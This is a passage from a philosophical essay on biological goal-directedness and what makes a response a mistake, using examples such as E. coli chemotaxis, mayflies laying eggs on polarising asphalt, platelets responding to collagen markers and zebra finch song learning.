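Death is a weaker example than a fall back to the ground. Death is like the falcon's tiredness after a long chase, because nothing compensates when something postpones it. If a vet cures a dog's infection, the dog's body does not start dying in some other way. A fall back to the ground is as hard to exclude as the marble in the bowl.

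Fulda could exclude both by requiring the system to reach its goal by drawing on its repertoire in response to its affordances, since falling doesn't draw on a repertoire. But he defines affordances partly by whether they help the system pursue its goals. He accepts this circularity, but it means we can't use his definition to find out what a system's goals are.

Some writers instead define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches by *adaptive* responses. DiFrisco and Gawne ask what "adaptive" means here. Male *Antechinus*, small marsupials, mate so frenziedly that they die soon after the breeding season, whereas males kept away from females live longer. This looks self-destructive, and we can find out whether it is adaptive only by counting their offspring. If that is the only test, we have to rely on natural selection to identify the goal.

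### Ball's reply

The science writer Philip Ball accuses them of a category error in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He agrees that agency arises from feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection, but denies that this makes it unreal or useless. We can explain photosynthesis by what happens to light and electrons in certain molecules, and melting by what happens to the bonds between water molecules, but nobody concludes that biologists should stop talking about photosynthesis or physicists about melting.

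Ball adds that natural selection is a precondition of a fox's chase but doesn't explain how the chase goes. Foxes evolved to hunt hares, but a particular fox may be well fed, or busy with its cubs. Whatever it does, we could say afterwards that some evolved tendency was responsible. He thinks explaining vision by natural selection alone, without mentioning optics or the brain, would be equally inadequate.

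This is a good objection to the claim that goal-directedness *is* adaptation. It is less effective against DiFrisco and Gawne's whole position, because they rely on mechanisms, not selection, to explain particular behaviour. With *E. coli*, the equations show how the cell climbs, and selection explains why it climbs towards things that tend to be good for it. Ball's comparison doesn't help Fulda much either, because if agency is like melting, physical causes can explain it completely.

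Ball also defends saying that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues its victim just as a fox pursues a hare. DiFrisco and Gawne had used a phage and a bacterium to illustrate how readily people see purposes in moving shapes. They seem to have the stronger argument, since phages can't propel themselves and reach bacteria by drifting. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium would have been a better example for Ball, because it changes direction to follow the bacterium.

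Ball concedes in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that biologists don't yet have a proper theory of agency, one that would explain how organisms set their goals and combine information to decide what to do. Henry Potter, who is working on one with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, tells him that the main task is to find ways to measure different dimensions of agency. If they succeed, agency will become more like viscosity, which can already be measured. Okasha suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity.

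The essay also gives an example in which behaviour comes before selection. When animals start eating a new plant, different inherited traits become useful to them, and their descendants may evolve to suit the new diet. This shows that behaviour can be a cause of evolution, which most biologists already accept. But DiFrisco can still say that "decision" is a convenient name for the mechanism that led the animals to try the plant.

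### One cell and many kinds of pursuer

Much of this dispute depends on what we are trying to explain. If we ask why one *E. coli* cell tumbled less after a rise in sugar, the feedback mechanism explains it more precisely than the goal does. We can also use the mechanism to work out how long the effect will last and what would prevent it.

We may instead want to know why such different organisms behave so similarly. *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) reports that most bacteria have several versions of the proteins in the *E. coli* network, and more complicated pathways. White blood cells crawl towards their targets, and cheetahs run. Knowing all about CheR would not help us understand why these organisms all tend to end up where their targets are.

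Integral feedback can explain part of the similarity among the systems that have it. Natural selection applies to more of them, since cells and cheetahs that reached food left more descendants, whatever mechanism they used. But an engineer's feedback circuit or a homing torpedo need not have evolved. All of these systems do what reaching their targets requires. We could use that generalisation to predict how an unfamiliar pursuer would behave, but it doesn't explain why they all behave this way.

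Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, think explanations by goals are useful mainly because they are short. They separate the question of whether a system is a candidate for having goals from the question of how to explain what it does. To answer the first, we imagine moving the system to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce there. A bacterium could, but a heart could not unless a surgeon connected it to the right vessels. The second is a choice between explaining what the system does step by step, which they call an *algorithmic* explanation, and mentioning a purpose, which they call a *teleonomic* one.

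| | Algorithmic explanation | Teleonomic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* (a candidate for having goals) | More sugar makes its receptors less active, so it tumbles less. | It swims up the gradient to get food. |
| A heart (not a candidate) | Its muscle contracts and forces blood into the arteries. | It is for pumping blood. |

All four explanations can be useful, even though the heart has no goals. Bourrat and Barron deny that the teleonomic explanations are irreducible to physical mechanisms. In their view, Walsh showed only that the two kinds of explanation are compatible. They also warn that a short explanation can mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, and so overlooked that the workers collectively control her.

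Their test seems too strict as a test for goals. A mule can't reproduce, but it can look after itself in a field and clearly tries to get food. Still, their account of what teleonomic explanations are good for fits *E. coli* well. A biologist who knew only what a newly discovered bacterium fed on could guess that it would move towards that substance, and could then look for the receptors.

*Mind Everywhere* defends a larger role for goals. It argues that if a mechanism were always enough, there would be no reason to stop at molecules, yet nobody would design a medicine by modelling the quantum structure of space. This is a good argument for choosing whichever level of description is most useful, but the equations of integral feedback are already well above the level of molecules, and they don't mention goals. To show that we need goals as well, we would have to find something that we can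 predict correctly from goals but not from feedback and selection.

DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that this is possible, because nobody can switch off an organism's agency and see whether its wounds still heal. But experimenters can instead change what an outcome is worth to the organism, as in the devaluation experiments on rats, and a similar experiment is conceivable for bacteria. Suppose we alter an *E. coli* cell so that it can still detect a certain sugar but no longer digest it. The sugar no longer nourishes the cell, so on Fulda's account the cell should, other things equal, respond differently, whereas on Barkai and Leibler's model it should climb the gradient exactly as before.

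## Mayflies on a dry road: what makes a response a mistake

A bacterium that climbed towards a sugar it could no longer digest would seem to be making a mistake, even if all its proteins were working normally. Mayflies do something similar in the wild. They grow up in streams and lakes, live only briefly as winged adults and lay their eggs on water. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species near Budapest whose females also lay on a dry road beside their creek. Each packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, none of which survive on asphalt.

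The females flew over the road in the same zigzag as over water, touched down several times and laid their eggs. They preferred smooth, dark patches and turned back when they reached the edge of one. Kriska and colleagues suspected the cause was *polarised* light, which vibrates mostly in one direction. Light reflected from a flat, smooth surface such as calm water vibrates mostly horizontally, and many water insects use this to find water.

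To test this, they laid sheets of different materials on the road at dusk, changed their positions at random, and counted how many mayflies landed on a 10-centimetre square in 30 seconds. The table gives their total counts for one species, *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, on three evenings. A dash means the material was not tested that evening.

| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Polarisation | Landings, 23 May 1996 (14 counts) | Landings, 17 June 1996 (10 counts) | Landings, 11 May 1997 (24 counts) |
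|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | 530 | 217 | 651 |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | – | 38 | – |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | – | – | 29 |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | 10 | – | – |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | – | 3 | 2 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | 4 | – | 12 |

Neither darkness nor shininess alone can explain the result. The matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, and the foil and the white plastic were shiny too. The surfaces were equally warm, and the two plastics were the same material, so they should have smelled the same. The swarm followed the black plastic when the researchers lifted it and moved it slowly, keeping it flat, but ignored it when they held it upright, so that the light it reflected would have vibrated vertically.

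They did not count landings on the asphalt or the creek, so the table doesn't show how the two compare. But dry asphalt polarised light by about 31 per cent, between the figures for the black plastic and the best of the cloths. The creek's polarisation was patchy because of ripples and because light from under the water weakened it. Kriska and colleagues therefore suggest that a road can be a *supernormal stimulus*, which attracts an animal more strongly than the natural thing it resembles. If so, the females weren't just settling for asphalt because they couldn't find water.

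The mayflies' choices also depended on what they were doing. When the researchers netted mayflies over the black plastic and released them over another material, the mayflies flew back to the plastic. But once swarming was over and they were looking for somewhere to rest, they settled on all the materials about equally.

### A failure or a mistake?

Suppose that a female mayfly's goal is to lay her eggs in water. We can then distinguish what she tends to do, what her goal requires, and what her goal would require if things were as she *registers* them, meaning as they seem to her from what she can detect. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

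| Where she is | What she tends to do | What her goal requires | What it would require if things were as she registers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over an open stretch of the creek | lays there | laying there or elsewhere in the creek | laying there or elsewhere in the creek |
| Over smooth, dark asphalt | lays there | going to the creek | laying there or on similar surfaces |
| Over water that barely polarises light | flies on | laying there or elsewhere in the water | flying on |

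The mayfly's behaviour always fits the last column, but over asphalt it doesn't fit the second-to-last. So Fulda's first counterfactual is false of her on the road, as it was of the cheetah that ran into a hidden pit.

Not every failure is a mistake in this sense. In *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, Moosavi gives the example of someone who goes to the market for sweet lemons, which sell out before she arrives. She fails to get any, but she wasn't wrong to go. Similarly, a mayfly that lays her eggs in the creek hasn't made a mistake if a fish eats them. She does make one if she lays them on asphalt, because what she registers is already wrong when she lays.

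The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used registration to repair Charles Taylor's idea of a teleological law. Slightly simplified, his starting point in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) was a law like this:

Whenever doing M would bring about G, the animal does M.

The mayflies break this law whenever they lay on the road. Bennett therefore changed it:

Whenever the animal *registers* that doing M would bring about G, it does M.

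Roughly, Bennett says that an animal registers that something is so if its surroundings are relevantly similar to surroundings in which it is obviously so. Which similarities are relevant depends on what the animal can detect. Registering is less demanding than believing, which Bennett thought also involved being able to learn and to seek out information. A mayfly over asphalt registers that there is water below, because the road is like water in the respects she can detect. She can therefore be wrong while still conforming to the law.

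We can still test the new law, which implies that the mayflies should stop laying if we make the road detectably different from water. They did ignore its lighter, rougher patches. But the law doesn't show that the goal is water. We could say instead that a female's goal is to lay on anything that polarises light strongly, and that she registers the road correctly. Both descriptions fit every landing, but laying on the road is a mistake only if the goal is water. We had the same difficulty with the mouse that might have been seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

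Bennett also thought that teleological explanations were worth having only where no single mechanistic explanation covered the same cases. By that test, the mayflies' behaviour may not call for a teleological explanation. The mechanistic rule that they lay eggs wherever light from below is strongly and horizontally polarised seems to cover the creek, the road and the plastic. An insect that found water in several unrelated ways would be a better candidate for teleological explanation.

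### Responding to markers

Mistakes like the mayflies' may be common, because organisms rarely respond directly to what matters to them. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) calls the thing an organism responds to a *marker*. Platelets, for example, start a blood clot when a vessel is injured, but they can't detect the injury itself. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury usually exposes. The same sequence can be exposed on a fatty deposit in an artery that isn't injured, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

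Markers are useful despite this risk. Injuries vary a lot, but the amino acid sequence is always the same and easy to detect. Food takes hours to nourish the body, and animals have to stop eating before then, so they rely partly on how stretched the stomach is. Other organisms can also exploit markers, as the Venus flytrap does by smelling like food to flies.

Hill and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the marker's physical structure whether a response is mistaken. A very different molecule might start clots just as reliably, while a slightly different one might start them too late. They conclude that goal-directed behaviour is entirely normative, since an action has to be accurate, effective and well timed.

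This is a good account of how mistakes happen, but it takes the goals for granted. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy had objected that when the immune system attacks the body's own cells, Nagel would have to say that its goal was to destroy them. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, and that the attack is misdirected because the markers on the body's cells look the same as those on an infection. An immunologist would surely agree. But Matthen and Levy were asking what makes destroying infections the goal, and we can ask the same about mayflies and water.

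### Where the standard might come from

The most direct answer appeals to natural selection. Mayflies that headed for polarised light left more descendants because the light usually came from water. So the function of this response is to get eggs into water, and on a road it fails to do that. This also gives us a reason to choose water over polarised light as the goal, since finding polarised light would have been useless to the mayflies' ancestors if it hadn't led to water.

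New traits are harder for this view to explain. On a related view, the characteristic life of a species sets the standard for its members. Moosavi objects to that view that whether an individual's new trait is good for it shouldn't depend on whether the trait later spreads. Suppose a mutation made one mayfly avoid roads. Selection would not yet have given this behaviour a function, but avoiding roads seems to be what she should do. A selection theorist could reply that the rest of her egg-laying behaviour still has the function of getting eggs into water, and that avoiding roads contributes to this.

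A more basic worry is that we learn from selection only what the response did in the past. It doesn't obviously follow that a mayfly *should* do the same now. Someone could accept the whole history and say only that the response used to lead to water and now often leads to asphalt.

On the organisational account, the standard comes from the living system itself. As Barandiaran and Rama explain it, organisms use energy to keep rebuilding their own parts, and the parts rely on one another. The heart's function is to pump blood at a certain rate, because the other organs need this to maintain themselves and the whole body. So an organism has to do certain things if it is to go on existing, and defenders of the account treat these requirements as norms.

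Fulda objects that many failures, such as failing to catch an insect or to lower body temperature slightly, don't threaten an animal's existence. The mayflies are an even clearer case, because a female will soon die wherever she lays, and laying in water does nothing to maintain her. The objection still applies if a defender takes the self-maintaining system to be the whole line of descent, because laying eggs on the road is a mistake even though losing one packet would rarely endanger the line.

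Bedau gives a reason to think self-maintenance isn't enough anyway. A plant needs water to survive, and the vortex in a draining bath needs water to keep going. But water is good only for the plant, because the vortex has no interests. If goals have to involve something good, we can say that laying eggs on asphalt is a mistake because it is bad for the offspring. Moosavi similarly denies that a pendulum is failing when something keeps it from coming to rest, since there is nothing good about its being at rest.

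This explains why we care about the mayflies' eggs and not about pendulums. But people can make mistakes even when nothing good is at stake. Kodaj's man who counts blades of grass for no reason still makes a mistake if he counts one twice. A burglar who breaks into an empty house when he meant to break into the one next door has made a mistake, even if everyone is better off, including him. The standard in these cases seems to come from what the person was trying to do, whether or not it was worth doing.

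Bedau's view also depends on what we think about value. He notes that if we project values onto nature, we may have to say that we project purposes too. The standard by which we judge the mayflies would then come from us.

### A toy under the wrong cover

Barandiaran and Rama look for the error in how an animal's actions fit together. They illustrate this with an experiment on infants aged 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches towards A again.

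They explain that the infant's movements conflict. Its memory of the previous searches draws it towards A, while what it has just seen draws it towards B, and it may even look at B as it goes to A. So the error is a failure to coordinate the infant's movements, first with each other and then with the goal of getting the toy.

They also require a failure to matter to the agent, which should then adjust, try something else or give up in a way that makes sense given its other goals. Infants meet this requirement at least sometimes. They look at the people around them more after searching in the wrong place, and some search in the right place after a few more attempts. The requirement is meant to solve a problem for theories that identify a goal with whatever state a system settles into. On these theories, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal.

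The account fits the infants well, but we can't tell from a lack of coordination which movement was wrong. When an infant looks at B but reaches for A, we could restore coordination by having the infant look at A. To explain why that would be no improvement, we have to add that the infant wants the toy and that the toy is at B.

Barandiaran and Rama's account fits the mayflies less well, because their movements stay coordinated. They fly, touch down and lay eggs on the road just as they would at the creek. Some water insects land on an unsuitable surface and soon leave, but Kriska and colleagues never saw these mayflies do so. If failure must affect the agent's behaviour, then perhaps laying eggs in water was never the female's goal. Barandiaran and Rama could accept this and say that her mistake is of a different, purely biological kind, since their account is about animals with a network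 of habits.

Finally, we could stop looking for a source. Walsh and Fulda hold that goals require their means and that we can't explain this requirement in other terms. This view covers the man counting grass as easily as the mayflies, and it doesn't require us to find something that all mistakes endanger. But it doesn't help with the question we needed to answer, which is whether the mayflies' goal is water or polarised light.

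Fulda would also have to add something like registration to his account of affordances. Asphalt doesn't help a mayfly lay her eggs in water, but she treats it as if it did, and we can't describe this without mentioning how the road seems to her.

### Does the target require a left turn?

Fulda gets from goals to norms in a single step, by saying that a system is required, other things equal, to do whatever is hypothetically necessary for its goal. For the mayfly, the argument would go like this:

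1. Her eggs will hatch only if she lays them in water.
2. Her goal is for them to hatch.
3. So she ought to lay them in water.

Suppose that a torpedo's target is on its left. The torpedo's goal is to hit the target, and it will do so only if it turns left. Should we conclude that it *ought* to turn left?

In one sense, the torpedo does have to turn left, because it will miss otherwise. But this kind of necessity doesn't favour hitting over missing, since we can also say what the torpedo has to do in order to miss. Similarly, a volcano has to build up pressure to erupt, but nobody would say that a volcano without enough pressure was doing something wrong. So the standard for what counts as a mistake can't come from the first premise.

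It might come from the second, but if having a goal just means tending to reach a certain outcome, the premises support only a prediction that the torpedo will probably turn left. "Ought" sometimes means no more than this, as when we say that the train ought to be here by now. Fulda needs a different sense. We know that the torpedo that corrects its heading by 2.2 times the error will turn too far, so in the predictive sense it ought to, even though that is too far for hitting the target.

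Fulda could reply that a torpedo's goals come from its designers, whereas an organism's goals are its own. This difference is real, and it may explain why we blame the designers when a torpedo misses. But the necessity is the same for the torpedo and the mayfly, so Fulda would still have to explain what makes a goal an organism's own and why goals of that sort set standards.

Even when people need something to achieve a goal, it doesn't follow that they ought to get it. A poisoner may need a tasteless poison, but he ought to give up the plan. Many philosophers would say that he ought *either* to take the means *or* to drop the goal. Consistency of this kind is a real standard, but it applies to people because they can reconsider their goals, and it is hard to see how it could apply to a mayfly.

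Perhaps we don't need a stronger sense of "ought". On a deflationary view, calling the landing a mistake only means that the mayfly did something that normally gets eggs into water, but did it where that doesn't work. Turning left is appropriate for hitting the target, and laying eggs on asphalt is inappropriate for producing young mayflies. These are facts about what leads to what. DiFrisco and Gawne, who think an organism's goals are just the outcomes that helped its ancestors, could accept this view.

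The deflationary view meets most of a biologist's needs. We can use it to explain why the eggs die and to predict that a rougher, lighter road surface would save them. Its weakness is that any goal we choose gives us a standard. The same landing is a success relative to the goal of laying on polarising surfaces, and a torpedo that runs straight past a ship succeeds relative to the goal of missing it. So we still need some reason to prefer one standard, such as the mayflies' evolutionary history or the torpedo designers' plans. Since nobody thinks a mayfly deserves criticism, an ordinary fact of this kind seems to be enough for mayflies and torpedoes.

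### Disposed to get it wrong

We return to the problem of how a falcon's turn can be late if the falcon is disposed to turn at exactly that moment. Saul Kripke raised a similar problem in 1982 about what people mean by "plus". We are disposed to make mistakes when we add long numbers, so the right answer can't simply be the one we are disposed to give.

If a system's goal is whatever it usually achieves, a mistake stops being a mistake once it is common enough. Kriska and colleagues report that a few square metres of black plastic attracted all the mayflies swarming over the road within several tens of metres. If someone covered the whole valley in plastic, most eggs would end up on it, and by this definition the mayflies would be laying them in the right place.

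We could also ask what a female would do if she registered her surroundings correctly. This is better because an experimenter could try it, for example by giving mayflies another way to tell asphalt from water. But the proposal works only if we already know what she is supposed to register, because if it is polarised light, she already registers it correctly.

A more promising idea is that some of a system's dispositions correct others. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* eats bacteria, and some harmful bacteria smell like its food. Hill and colleagues describe worms that approach this smell at first but learn to avoid it. Such a worm is disposed to approach the wrong bacteria, but it is also disposed to change this response after it turns out badly. Similarly, if our falcon misses and turns earlier next time, the change gives us some reason to call its first turn late, and this reason doesn't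 depend on our own view of what falcons ought to do.

Hill and colleagues have an even better example in the zebra finch. A young male learns his father's song and practises it thousands of times. When he happens to sing a version closer to his father's, certain dopamine-releasing neurons become more active, and his singing gradually improves. He seems to measure his attempts against an internal standard. His song can fall short of that standard even when he sings as he is disposed to.

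Even so, a change is a correction only if it goes in the right direction. A disease might make a worm that had learned to avoid harmful bacteria start approaching them again, and we wouldn't say that the disease had corrected it. To exclude such cases, we could require the change to happen *because* the earlier response failed. But a response fails only relative to a goal, so we would have to identify the goal first. We can identify the finch's goal by finding out which song he memorised and checking that his singing gets closer to it. We have found no such process in the mayflies, so we have to rely on how landing on surfaces that reflect polarised light helped their ancestors. If a female touched the asphalt, found it dry and carried her eggs on to the creek, her own behaviour would give us a reason to call the landing a mistake.
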